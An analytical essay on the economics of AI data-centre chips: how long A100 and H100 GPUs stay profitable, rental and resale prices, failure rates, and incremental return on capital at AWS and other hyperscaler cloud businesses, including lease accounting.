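On 8 October 2026, Massed Compute, a small cloud company, listed Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, for rent at $1.35 an hour and its successor, the H100, at $2.73 (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*). An Nvidia server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, and one with eight H100s draws up to 10.2. Suppose running a kilowatt of servers costs $1,600 a year, a little over half of it for electricity, and customers rent the chips 60% of the time.

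| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, including its share of the server | 0.81 kW | 1.28 kW |
| Revenue per year | $7,100 | $14,300 |
| Running cost per year | $1,300 | $2,000 |
| Cash left per year | $5,800 | $12,300 |
| Hourly rent below which to switch off | $0.25 | $0.39 |

Rents would have to fall by more than 80% before switching off either chip saved money. Some of the A100s on offer are less than six years old, since Nvidia kept selling the model for several years, but even the oldest would earn far more in rent than they cost to run.

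### When power is scarce

Electricity costs little compared with these rents, but a company may be unable to get more of it. An old chip then takes up power that a new one could use, and the owner has to compare what each would earn per kilowatt. The old chip should stay if

(old revenue − running cost) ÷ old kilowatts > (new revenue − running cost − capital cost) ÷ new kilowatts.

Only the new chip bears a capital cost, because the owner has already paid for the old one.

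*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiles prices for new capacity from company filings and presentations. IREN, which builds AI data centres and rents capacity to Microsoft, bought $5.8 billion of servers for 200 megawatts, or $29,000 per kilowatt. Over six years at a 10% cost of capital, that comes to $6,700 a year per kilowatt. Microsoft pays IREN about $9,700 a year per kilowatt under a five-year contract. IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in more than $20,000 a year per kilowatt, and CoreWeave gets about $40,000 on contracts of three to six months.

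The table compares these prices with those of chips already in place. The H100 row uses a one-year contract price of $2.40 an hour. This is the middle of the April 2026 range in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which tracks rents across many sellers. The A100 row uses Massed Compute's price, with the chips rented 60% of the time.

| One kilowatt for one year | Revenue | Running cost | Capital cost | Left over |
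|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s already installed | $16,500 | $1,600 | | $14,900 |
| A100s already installed | $8,700 | $1,600 | | $7,100 |
| New servers, five-year contract | $9,700 | $1,600 | $6,700 | $1,400 |
| New servers, three-year contract | $20,000 | $1,600 | $6,700 | $11,700 |
| New servers, three to six months | $40,000 | $1,600 | $6,700 | $31,700 |

If new servers earn the three-year price throughout their lives, the owner should keep the H100s and replace the A100s. The result for the H100s is close. Replacing them would be the better choice at about $23,200 per kilowatt, and IREN says it is discussing contracts at about $25,000. At $40,000, replacement would be an easy choice, but few owners could count on that price for six years.

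Resale value also favours replacement. Suppose an H100 would sell for $10,000 today and $6,000 in a year. Keeping it for that year would cost the owner $5,000 ($4,000 in lost resale value and $1,000 in interest), or about $3,900 per kilowatt. Subtracting that from the H100's earnings leaves $11,000 per kilowatt, slightly less than the new servers would make on a three-year contract.

Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) gives the example of a 50-megawatt data centre that can't draw any more power. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, replacing every old chip doubles the output, so the investment firm calls old chips in a data centre like this a liability. Whether the owner gains from replacing them depends on the price of computing. If the old chips bring in $16,500 per kilowatt and customers pay in proportion to the computing they get,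 new chips add another $16,500 per kilowatt for a capital cost of $6,700. But if a glut cut the price of computing by two-thirds, new chips would add only $5,500, and the owner would do better to keep the old ones.

High rents keep old chips earning well above their running costs, but where power is the bottleneck, they also make replacing those chips more profitable. In a glut, owners have less reason to replace old chips, but rents could fall towards running costs.

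Scarce power does not always force companies to retire old chips. Amin Vahdat, who works on Google's AI infrastructure, says in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, are 100% utilised even though it is short of power. Google is also short of land, permits and much else in the supply chain. A company can't replace old chips if it can't get new ones, and new chips may not suit an old building.

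### The case for about three years

Research Affiliates argues that an H100's economic life is closer to three years than to five. It assumes that customers rent the chip 60% of the time. It starts with the rental revenue and subtracts running costs, straight-line depreciation over five years and a charge of 8% of the chip's book value at the start of the year. Fortune reports that the calculation gives a profit of $36,000 in the second year, or 137% of book value, and a loss of just over $4,400 in the fourth, or 34% of book value.

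Those percentages imply that the chip cost about $33,000. At that price, the fourth-year loss is consistent with a rent of about $1 an hour and running costs of about $2,000 a year. The chip would still bring in about $3,300 a year more than it costs to run, and Research Affiliates accepts that its owner would keep it in service. The loss comes from depreciation and the capital charge, which relate to money already spent. So the calculation shows a poor return in year four, which matters a great deal to investors, but it does not show that the chip has reached the end of its economic life.

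The rent itself is a larger problem. Research Affiliates says rents peaked near $8 an hour in 2024, then fell below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026, and it cites an index from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU rents. Published figures from that index and from SemiAnalysis look very different from these.

| Period | SemiAnalysis index | SemiAnalysis one-year contracts | Silicon Data index |
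|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | |
| July–September 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 | $3.06 (September) |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.36 (June) |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.43 |
| April–May 2026 | | $2.10–2.70 (April) | $2.64 (May) |

The Silicon Data figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), and the February figure comes from a user's post on the investing platform moomoo. The May figure comes from *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, which also compares Silicon Data's index with its rival Ornn's. Ornn's index rose to about $3.20 and then fell sharply, while Silicon Data's rose gently, but they ended May within about a cent of each other.

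H100 rental prices had not collapsed by the autumn either. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying specialist AI clouds $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53, so advertised prices can be a poor guide to what customers pay.

A note in the Research Affiliates article explains most of the conflict. The figure of less than $1 refers only to the spot market, where sellers offer spare capacity cheaply and can usually take it back at short notice. According to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, one such H100 rental was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024, which would take a price of $8 down to about $0.96. But this greatly exaggerates the fall in rent on a typical H100, because it compares what desperate customers paid when chips were scarce with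 what sellers later accepted for spare capacity.

The starting figure of $36,000 is also doubtful. To earn that much in its second year on the stated assumptions, the chip would have needed to rent for almost $9 an hour all year. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* puts rents above $8 an hour in the 2023 shortage, but SemiAnalysis's average for the first quarter of 2024 was $5.78.

The next table repeats the calculation for an H100 bought at the start of 2023. It uses SemiAnalysis's average rents for 2024 and 2025 and the October transaction price for 2026.

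| Year of use | Hourly rent | Profit | Return on opening book value | Profit in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2024) | $4.73 | $14,100 | 53% | $36,000 |
| 3 (2025) | $3.16 | $6,400 | 32% | not reported |
| 4 (2026) | $2.74 | $4,700 | 36% | −$4,400 |

At market rents, the chip makes much less in its second year than Research Affiliates calculated, but it is still profitable in its fourth. It would make a loss that year only if it rented for less than $1.84 an hour. The return rises slightly in the fourth year only because the book value has shrunk.

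One-year contracts give a similar result despite their lower hourly price, because the customer pays for idle hours too. When the price reached its low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, a contract brought in $14,900 a year, compared with about $10,200 in depreciation, capital charge and running costs for a three-year-old chip.

Research Affiliates concedes that spot prices can overshoot and that hyperscalers may keep their chips busier than other owners do. Its broader point that profit fades before the end of a six-year schedule still holds after the correction, since profit fell by two-thirds over these three years.

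### The case for five years or more

A100s provide the best evidence that customers will pay for an old design. moomoo's post put the Silicon Data A100 index at $1.40 an hour in February, 58% of the H100's rent, and Massed Compute charged about the same for an A100 in October. Massed Compute also raised the price of the L40S, a smaller card, from $0.88 to $0.97 an hour in September.

Renewals are stronger evidence than list prices because a customer who has already used the chips is agreeing to keep paying for them. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave renewed some older A100s for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract. A three-year renewal signed in 2026 lasts until 2029, when even an A100 installed in 2023 would be six years old. CoreWeave also told investors that it had raised prices by about 25% across its GPU types in July. But it didn't say what share of its A100s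 customers had renewed, and a company is more likely to announce good renewals than bad ones.

An executive at one of the older specialist clouds gives a similar account in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, saying that its fleet includes fully depreciated GPUs and that people who expected to throw chips away after five years were "completely wrong". The executive has an obvious interest in that being true, so Microsoft's decisions to retire equipment are stronger evidence. In 2023 Microsoft retired three kinds of rented Azure machine that used Nvidia chips launched seven to nine years earlier, according to an analysis quoted by MBI Deep Dives. The machines were in service for less time than that, because Microsoft installed the chips some time after their launch.

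These chips last because their owners can move them to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a GPU spends its first two years training large models, the next two on inference (running trained models) for customers who want fast answers, and the last two on work that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk. MBI Deep Dives quotes an example in which an A100 bought for training in 2021 moves to fast inference in 2024 and to bulk work in 2026.

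Small models create some of this demand. Mills compares cards for three of them, one of which only sorts text into categories, and finds that the best card differs by model. A hyperscaler has more uses for old GPUs than a specialist cloud does, including video and its own data analysis.

The cascade needs enough undemanding work for older servers, which is easy to find when the fleet is growing fast. In the earlier example, where purchases grow by 50% a year, servers in their fifth and sixth years make up only 12% of the equipment by cost. If purchases stop growing, that share rises to a third. The company would then need almost three times as large a share of its work to suit old machines, probably while demand was weak.

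Software can also make old chips more productive. On Microsoft's October 2025 results call, Nadella said the company had increased the output of each GPU running two widely used OpenAI models by more than 30% in a quarter. But if rivals make similar gains, the price of each answer will probably fall, and the chips' owner may not earn more per hour.

New chips also benefit from better software, often more than older ones do. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, now produce 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per second on demanding work as H100-type chips did a year ago. If customers could get all the Blackwells they wanted, few would pay much to do such work on an H100. Yet rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by 40% between October 2025 and April 2026, which suggests that customers could not get enough new chips,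 or had plenty of work on which Blackwell's advantage was much smaller.

### How often chips fail

Measured failure rates are too low to suggest that GPUs last only one or two years. The research cluster that Zeoli cites replaced fewer than 1% of its GPUs a year. Meta published less favourable data in 2024, covering 54 days of training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta traced 220 of those stops to a GPU or its memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would cause a stop each year.

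Most of the gap between 1% and 9% probably comes from what each figure counts. One faulty chip can stop a training run that uses thousands, but the operator can often restart or repair the chip. The difference between a temporary fault and a dead chip matters for returns. In the example of $100 of servers with a 24.3% IRR, losing 1% of the servers each year without replacing them would lower the IRR to 23.5%, while losing 9% a year would lower it to about 17%.

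Both sets of data come from fairly new chips, and nobody yet has six years of failure data on H100s running at full load. With use, transistors gradually degrade and electric current shifts the metal in a chip's wiring. Concern about such ageing is growing as components shrink, according to a technical review quoted by MBI Deep Dives. The old Azure machines are reassuring about age but less so about heat, because their GPUs drew at most 300 watts each, while an H100 draws up to 700.

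### Whether networks and cooling outlast the chips

Until 2024, Amazon expected its networking equipment to last a year longer than its servers. That is plausible in ordinary data centres, where a company can replace servers one at a time and keep the network. The two are harder to separate in AI data centres, because Nvidia now sells racks that join 72 Blackwell chips through switches and cabling designed for that generation. Replacing the chips therefore means replacing most of the rack. The data-centre owner may keep some of the network between racks, but newer chips often need faster links.

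If $15 of the $100 spent on servers goes on networking that the next set can reuse, the next set costs $85. If that set brings in the same $33.3 a year, its IRR is about 32% instead of 24.3%. But the network has to last twelve years if each set of servers runs for six. Networking that lasts seven or eight years saves money only if the owner replaces the chips after three or four.

Cooling equipment lasts longer than chips, but it may not suit the next generation of them. Four H100 servers in a rack draw about 40 kilowatts, and air can cool them. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. If refitting the building added $10 to the cost of the next $100 of servers, their IRR would fall to about 20%. A building could still house Jassy's five or six generations of servers, but the owner may have to pay for changes between them.

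### Rents in a shortage and in a glut

Most of the evidence that chips have long lives comes from a period of shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for GPUs in early 2026, as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a quarter. H100s for immediate rental were sold out from February to April. Barkr's like-for-like index of resale prices was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. Vahdat said that customers wanted the latest chips but would "take whatever they can get". Old chips earn well in such a market, but their rents aren't evidence of what customers would pay if they could get newer ones.

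The years 2023 to 2025 are more informative, since supply was catching up with demand. SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rental price averaged about $3.00 in 2023, $2.36 in 2024 and $1.85 in 2025, a drop of almost 40% in two years. That is steeper than the fall in the earlier example, which cut the IRR to about 17%. The price then recovered to $2.40 by April 2026. An owner who rented the chip out one year at a time would have been exposed to the whole decline, while one with a five-year contract from 2023 would have avoided it. Demand was growing quickly throughout, so a real slump could push prices down further.

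Signs of a weaker market appeared in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some start-ups reserved too much capacity. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate that Parekh gives.

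Ornn's index for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell by 24% from its mid-October peak. The H200 index fell by 16% from early November and the B200 index by 9%. The H200, the oldest of the three, fell less than the B300, although simple obsolescence would have made it fall most. The falls followed a steep rise. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May, with smaller rises for the H100 and A100. So far, rents have lost part of their earlier gains, and at $5 an hour an H200 still earns many times its running cost.

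In a severe glut, old chips would sit idle more often as well as rent for less. If customers rented chips for only 30% of the hours instead of 60%, the rents below which owners should switch them off would double, to about $0.49 for an A100 and $0.78 for an H100. At the spot prices of less than $1 that Research Affiliates cites, an H100 would then be only just worth running. More efficient new chips could stay profitable at prices too low for old ones, so owners would switch off the oldest chips first.

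Such a change could come quickly because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, compared with 26.4 million in 2025 and 2026 combined. If demand grew more slowly than supply, older chips would have to compete with a very large number of better ones.

An Amazon server that enters use in 2026 on a five-year contract needs a new customer in 2031, so its earnings in year six depend on rents at that time. An A100 that rents well in 2026 is encouraging evidence about 2031, but it competes with far fewer newer chips than the 2026 server is likely to face then.

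## Incremental margins and analysts' forecasts of ROIC

Investors can't see what a particular batch of servers earns, but they can see how much a cloud business's profit and capital have grown. Incremental ROIC compares the two:

incremental ROIC = added revenue × incremental margin × (1 − tax rate) ÷ added capital

If each extra dollar of revenue requires $2 of extra capital, an incremental margin of 40% and a tax rate of 20% give a return on that capital of 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ 2, or 16%.

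### AWS between 2025 and 2026

AWS is the easiest hyperscaler cloud business to test, because Amazon publishes AWS's revenue, operating profit and assets separately. Amazon (2026), released on 29 October, covers the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon (2025) covers the same quarter a year earlier. Amazon's *Segment Information* gives AWS's assets at the end of each year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
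|---|---|---|
| Added revenue in the quarter | $46.0bn − $33.0bn | $13.0bn |
| Added operating profit | $17.8bn − $11.4bn | $6.4bn |
| Incremental margin | 6.4 ÷ 13.0 | 49% |
| Added profit at a yearly rate | 6.4 × 4 | $25.6bn |
| The same after 20% tax | 25.6 × 0.8 | $20.5bn |
| Assets added during 2025 | $252.6bn − $156.0bn | $96.6bn |
| Incremental ROIC | 20.5 ÷ 96.6 | 21% |

The two quarters may not be fully comparable, because Amazon recorded $1.8 billion of severance costs in the third quarter of 2025. These affected all its segments, and Amazon did not disclose AWS's share. If AWS bore a third of the costs, its underlying profit that quarter was $12.0 billion, and the incremental margin falls to 45% and the incremental ROIC to 19%. If AWS bore all of them, they fall to 35% and 15%. The shorter useful life that Amazon adopted for some servers in January 2025 does not distort the comparison,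 because it affects both quarters.

Multiplying one quarter by four also assumes that the gain will last. In the twelve months to September 2026, AWS's operating profit was about $17 billion higher than in the previous twelve months. Using that figure instead of $25.6 billion gives an incremental ROIC of 14%.

The incremental margin itself has moved around a great deal.

| Period, compared with a year earlier | Added revenue | Added operating profit | Incremental margin |
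|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16.8bn | $15.2bn | 90% |
| 2025 | $21.2bn | $5.8bn | 27% |
| January–March 2026 | $8.3bn | $2.6bn | 31% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.3bn | $6.4bn | 57% |
| July–September 2026 | $13.0bn | $6.4bn | 49% |

In 2024, AWS's depreciation rose by only $0.8 billion, partly because Amazon had just extended the useful life of its servers. In 2025, it rose by $8.1 billion. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 includes most of the $600 million gain on energy contracts, without which it would be about 51%. Amazon revalues these contracts every quarter, so a gain or loss may have affected the third-quarter figure too.

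A longer comparison smooths out some of this. Between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, AWS's annualised revenue rose by $93 billion and its annualised profit by $47 billion, an incremental margin of 50%. This supports the claim that margins have held as volume has grown.

An incremental margin can differ from the margin on new business because it also reflects changes in the margin on existing business. Had AWS kept the 34.5% margin it earned in the third quarter of 2025, the extra $13.0 billion of revenue would have brought in $4.5 billion of profit. The other $1.9 billion of added profit came from a higher margin across the whole business, including customers and servers AWS already had.

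### Which year's capital to count

The 21% figure is based on profit growth in the year to September 2026 and the capital that AWS added in calendar 2025, on average nine months earlier. Other choices give very different figures.

| Capital added in | Time before the profit | Added capital | Incremental ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 – September 2026 | None | about $149bn | 14% |
| Calendar 2025 | 9 months | $96.6bn | 21% |
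| October 2024 – September 2025 | 12 months | about $84bn | 24% |
| Calendar 2024 | 21 months | $47.4bn | 43% |

The first and third rows are estimates. They assume that AWS's assets grew evenly during 2024 and 2025. They also start from the $294.1 billion of AWS assets in Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March, and assume that AWS continued to receive three-quarters of Amazon's capex after that quarter.

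beelicapital (2026), in *Big Tech Incremental ROIC Analysis*, found a similar effect at Alphabet. The company's incremental ROIC before tax fell from 75% in 2024 to 22.8% in 2025. When the newsletter compared the 2025 rise in profit with the capital added in 2024, the result was 45%. It thinks the true return lies between the two 2025 figures, and reports that the version without a lag recovered to almost 40% in early 2026.

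The newsletter uses a lag because Alphabet's projects now take longer to finish. From 2011 to 2019, the company's unfinished construction was worth 70–75% of a year's capex, or about nine months of spending. Over the last three years, it averaged about 100%, or a full year.

A one-year lag multiplies incremental ROIC by the ratio of this year's added capital to last year's. AWS added twice as much capital in 2025 as in 2024, so a lag doubles its incremental ROIC for 2025 from 5% to 10%. Alphabet's figure doubles for the same reason. The faster a company increases its spending, the more a lag raises its incremental ROIC, regardless of the quality of the new projects.

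A one-year delay is still close to the average that Amazon's lead times imply, but it slightly overstates AWS's return because servers bought in early 2026 were already contributing to profit by September. A range of 14% to 24% is fairer than either figure alone. The whole range is above a 10% cost of capital, although the same method gave only 5% to 10% for 2025.

The accounts also allow a rough check on Jassy's payback of just under three years. AWS's quarterly depreciation was $2.9 billion higher in early 2026 than a year before. If the increase was the same in the third quarter, AWS was earning about $37 billion a year more before depreciation and tax than a year earlier. At that rate, the $96.5 billion of property and equipment it added in 2025 would pay for itself in 2.6 years, or 3.3 years without the profit from higher margins on existing business.

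This is encouraging because the $96.5 billion includes data centres as well as servers. It does not prove Jassy's figure, since some of the cash came from equipment AWS added in 2026. But some of the 2025 spending replaced old servers, which maintained existing revenue rather than adding to it.

### AI profits and ordinary cloud profits

Amazon doesn't report the profit it makes on AI. In July 2026 AWS's AI revenue was running at a little over $25 billion a year, about 15% of AWS's total revenue. AWS's operating margin for that quarter was about 38%, excluding the energy gain. If AI had made no profit, a 44% margin on everything else would have produced the same overall margin.

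AI accounts for a larger share of AWS's growth than of its total revenue. AI revenue had at least doubled in a year, so it contributed at least $12.5 billion of the $45 billion that AWS had added to its yearly revenue. It can't have contributed much more than $25 billion, even if it started from nothing. Ordinary cloud services therefore supplied about 45% to 72% of the growth, so AWS's incremental margin is only partly evidence about AI's margin.

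Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Amazon about this in July, noting that many investors expected AI to have lower margins. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, attributed the high AWS margin to efficiency, better use of capacity and control of fixed costs, and warned that it would fluctuate. Jassy repeated that AI margins were slightly ahead of those of the early cloud business, according to StatementDog's transcript.

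Jassy gave no margin for AI or the early cloud business, and did not say whether he was comparing them after the same number of years, at the same revenue or with equipment of the same age. The early cloud business grew more slowly, so its margin already included several years of depreciation by the time it was large.

Dividing AWS into AI and ordinary cloud services might also understate what AI brings in. Jassy said that much of the work around AI models, such as the tools that AI agents use, runs on ordinary processors. Olsavsky said that customers who spend more on AI also spend more on other services. Some of the ordinary cloud profit therefore depends on the AI investment, though Amazon hasn't said how much.

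Even if AI margins match those of the early cloud, the returns may not, because ROIC also depends on how much capital each dollar of revenue needs.

| AWS | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 27% | 37% | 35% | 39% |
| Assets per dollar of revenue | $1.20 | $1.45 | $1.96 | about $2.05 |
| ROIC on closing assets, after 20% tax | 18% | 20% | 14% | about 15% |

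AWS's margin was eight percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2023, yet its ROIC was almost four points lower. Part of the extra capital was not yet in use, so some of the decline should reverse. But if AI permanently needs more capital per dollar of revenue, it needs a higher margin to earn the same return. A 15% ROIC requires a margin of 37.5% at $2 of capital per dollar of revenue and 56% at $3.

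### Research costs and late depreciation

Segment profits can also leave out spending that a cloud business depends on. Google Cloud reported an operating margin of 32% in the first quarter of 2026, but Alphabet records much of its AI research as a corporate cost outside the segment. Google Cloud's revenue was about $59 billion in 2025, so each $5 billion of research charged to it would have cut that year's margin by more than eight percentage points.

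Nobody can say exactly how much of the research cost belongs to the cloud business, because Google also uses the same models in search and other products. Shipp and Beale, of the brokerage LPL Financial, assign 30% of the unallocated costs to Google Cloud, which is a guess but better than assigning none.

The operating profits of Amazon's three segments add up to the company's total, so Amazon leaves no such cost outside them. But it decides how to divide shared costs among them, mostly according to use. Jassy says that Amazon is developing a frontier AI model for its own applications and for customers, and AWS's margin will depend partly on how much of the model's cost Amazon assigns to AWS.

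Depreciation raises a different problem, because it starts only when equipment enters service. AWS added $41.5 billion of property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of this was equipment with an average life of five and a half years, and the rest had an average life of 25 years, these additions would eventually raise yearly depreciation by about $5.6 billion, almost a fifth of AWS's annual rate at the time.

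The extra depreciation will lower the margin if customers arrive late or pay less than existing ones. The 49% incremental margin was earned on equipment that already had customers, so it may be too high for equipment still to come.

### A forecast for the average cloud business

In their July 2026 model, Shipp and Beale combine AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure into one average business. They leave out Meta and Oracle because their external cloud businesses are too new to provide reliable figures.

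The model's inputs vary in quality. AWS's revenue, profit, capex and depreciation come from its accounts. For Google Cloud, the model uses reported revenue, adjusts profit for research and estimates everything else. Microsoft does not publish separate profit or assets for Azure, so the model estimates all the Azure inputs, including 2025 revenue of about $90 billion. Invested capital is property and equipment after depreciation, plus the value of operating leases that have started.

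The model then uses analysts' consensus forecasts up to 2030. ROIC falls from 16.7% in 2025 to 13.9% in 2027, when the new equipment lowers it most, and recovers to 17.1% in 2030. Capex peaks at 104% of revenue in 2026. Three other cases change the assumptions. The last column of the table, calculated from the model's published figures, shows the return on the capital added after 2025.

| Case | Yearly revenue growth | Operating margin in 2030 | Depreciation as share of revenue in 2030 | ROIC in 2030 | Incremental ROIC, 2025–2030 |
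|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 34% | about 36% | 31.6% | 17.1% | 17% |
| Same demand, greater efficiency | 34% | 41.3% | below 27.5% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Weak demand, spending cut back | 22% | 24.4% | 43.0% | 8.7% | 6% |
| Weaker demand, spending continues | 18% | 17.5% | 52.5% | 4.7% | 1% |

The incremental figures vary more than the overall ones because the overall ones include the capital from 2025, which was already earning 16.7%. In the worst case, the business as a whole earns 4.7%, but the money it invested after 2025 earns almost nothing. Shipp and Beale place only this case below the cost of capital. If the cost of capital is 10%, as in the earlier examples, the third case, which they describe as realistic, also falls below it.

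None of the cases assumes that AI fails. The three clouds had combined revenue of about $278 billion in 2025. In the consensus case this grows to $1.2 trillion by 2030, and even in the worst case it more than doubles, to about $630 billion.

The cases differ in how much revenue the companies earn from the equipment they have bought. In the third case, 2030 revenue is 37% below consensus, but invested capital is only about 16% lower because the companies cut their spending late. In the fourth, revenue is 47% lower and capital only about 7% lower.

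Low revenue reduces ROIC in two ways. Each dollar of capital supports less revenue, and depreciation takes a larger share of that revenue, so the margin falls as well. Between the consensus and the third case, depreciation rises by 11.4 percentage points of revenue, and the operating margin falls by about the same amount as a result.

That also means that other costs in the model, such as electricity, staff and research, shrink in line with revenue, staying at about a third of it in both cases. This is reasonable if customers use less computing, but not if they use as much as expected and pay less for it, because the servers would still need the same electricity.

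If lower prices cause the revenue shortfall in the third case, and other costs depend on the amount of equipment rather than on revenue, those costs would take about 44% of revenue. The margin would fall to 13% and ROIC to a little under 5%, close to the worst case. A price war would therefore hurt returns more than the same loss of revenue from weak demand.

The consensus case also makes a demanding assumption, that costs other than depreciation will fall from about 52% of revenue to 33%. Without that fall, the margin could not rise while depreciation almost doubles as a share of revenue. AWS's results give some reason to think such a fall is possible. These costs fell from 59% of its revenue in 2023 to 43% in early 2026, and in the year to March 2026 they rose by only 34 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

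Since July, the outlook has improved for revenue and worsened for costs. Amazon now expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, while the consensus case requires the three clouds to grow by about 32% a year after 2026. But eight days after the model was published, Amazon raised its capex plan to cover more expensive memory, which adds to capital and depreciation without adding capacity.

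### Forecasts that start from capex

*Hyperscaler AI Capex*, an unsigned analysis, starts from the equipment rather than analysts' revenue forecasts. Its low estimate of returns depends on a guess that each dollar of capex brings in 50 cents of revenue a year.

Recent results from AWS are somewhat better than that. It added $96.5 billion of property and equipment in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annualized revenue was $52 billion higher than a year earlier, or 54 cents of new revenue per dollar added. But some of the additions replaced equipment that was wearing out. Subtracting 2025 depreciation of $21.5 billion, as a rough measure of replacement, leaves $75 billion of expansion and raises the figure to 69 cents.

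The larger difference is in costs. In the unsigned model, about 53 cents of each dollar of revenue is left before tax and depreciation, while AWS kept 66 cents of each added dollar in the year to March 2026. With the model's costs and annual revenue of 50 cents per dollar of capex, $100 of capex yields $26 a year before tax and depreciation. With AWS's costs and revenue of 69 cents, it yields $46. Pessimistic and optimistic forecasts can therefore differ greatly even if they assume the same server lifespan.

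beelicapital works in the opposite direction for Google Cloud. It assumes a 30% ROIC and a one-year lag, and infers that about $50 billion of Alphabet's $91 billion of capex in 2025 went to the cloud business. The calculation gives an idea of how Alphabet might have divided its spending, but it can't support the 30%, which it takes as given. The newsletter itself says that cloud returns could be in the teens or lower if demand from other companies slows.

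### Leases that have not started

When a company rents a data centre, it adds the value of the future rent to its balance sheet on the day it can start using the building. Until then, a signed lease appears only in the notes to the accounts, even though the company usually can't cancel it.

At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of these leases, mainly for data centres, starting at various dates up to its 2033 financial year (techstock01, 2026, *Microsoft*). The total is almost twice the $175 billion of capex Microsoft then expected for 2026, but it covers many years of rent, so it isn't comparable with a purchase price. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the rent would be about $22 billion a year, with a present value of roughly $228 billion at a 5% discount rate.

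At the end of March, Amazon had $106.3 billion of leases that had not yet started, covering warehouses and offices as well as data centres. The present value of its existing operating leases is 83% of the rent still due on them. At the same ratio, the leases that had not started would have a present value of about $88 billion.

| AWS, first quarter of 2026 | Assets | Yearly profit after 20% tax | ROIC |
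|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $294bn | $45bn | 15.4% |
| With all of Amazon's unstarted leases | $383bn | $45bn | 11.8% |

The second row is a lower limit because it includes every lease Amazon has signed but leaves out what the sites will earn. To keep its ROIC at 15.4%, AWS would need about $17 billion a year in extra operating profit from the leased sites, plus more to cover the servers inside them. AWS's yearly profit grew by more than $17 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, so the leases look affordable if growth continues, though Amazon will still owe the rent if it stops.

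Leases also weaken the argument that a hyperscaler can wait for demand before it spends most of the money. The company can still delay buying the servers, but it has committed to pay rent on the building for ten years or more.

### How Microsoft's longer building lives affect ROIC

Microsoft lengthened the estimated useful lives of its buildings, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which its capex excludes. This lowered its expected 2026 capex from about $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what it planned to build. techstock01 calls this an accounting trick. That is harsh, since Microsoft explained the effect to investors, but comparing its capex with earlier years requires adding the $15 billion back.

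The effect on ROIC depends on how an analyst measures capital. Suppose a cloud business owns $80 of assets and has a $20 lease with yearly interest of $1. With a finance lease, the interest is deducted after operating profit, which is $20. With an operating lease, the interest is part of the rent, so operating profit is $19.

| Treatment of the $20 lease | Profit after 20% tax | Capital | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|
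| Finance lease | $16.0 | $100 | 16.0% |
| Operating lease, included in capital | $15.2 | $100 | 15.2% |
| Operating lease, left out of capital | $15.2 | $80 | 19.0% |

The business occupies the same building in every row. An analyst who counts only property and equipment would think the business's return had improved by three points. Shipp and Beale avoid this mistake by including operating leases once the leases start. Adding the $1 of interest back to profit would bring the second row up to 16% as well.

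Some hyperscalers also rent data centres from separate companies that borrow money to build them. Outside investors own most of each company. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, for example, own 80% of the venture building Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The building and its debt can stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet during construction, but the hyperscaler may still bear much of the risk, particularly if it has guaranteed the site's value at the end of the lease.

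### Other gaps in the capital figure

AWS's assets don't include Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both promised to buy large amounts of computing from AWS. Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to invest up to $35 billion more. If it did so partly to win OpenAI's business, some of that money is a cost of AWS's growth. Amazon rightly excludes gains on the stakes, which were large in 2026, from operating profit.

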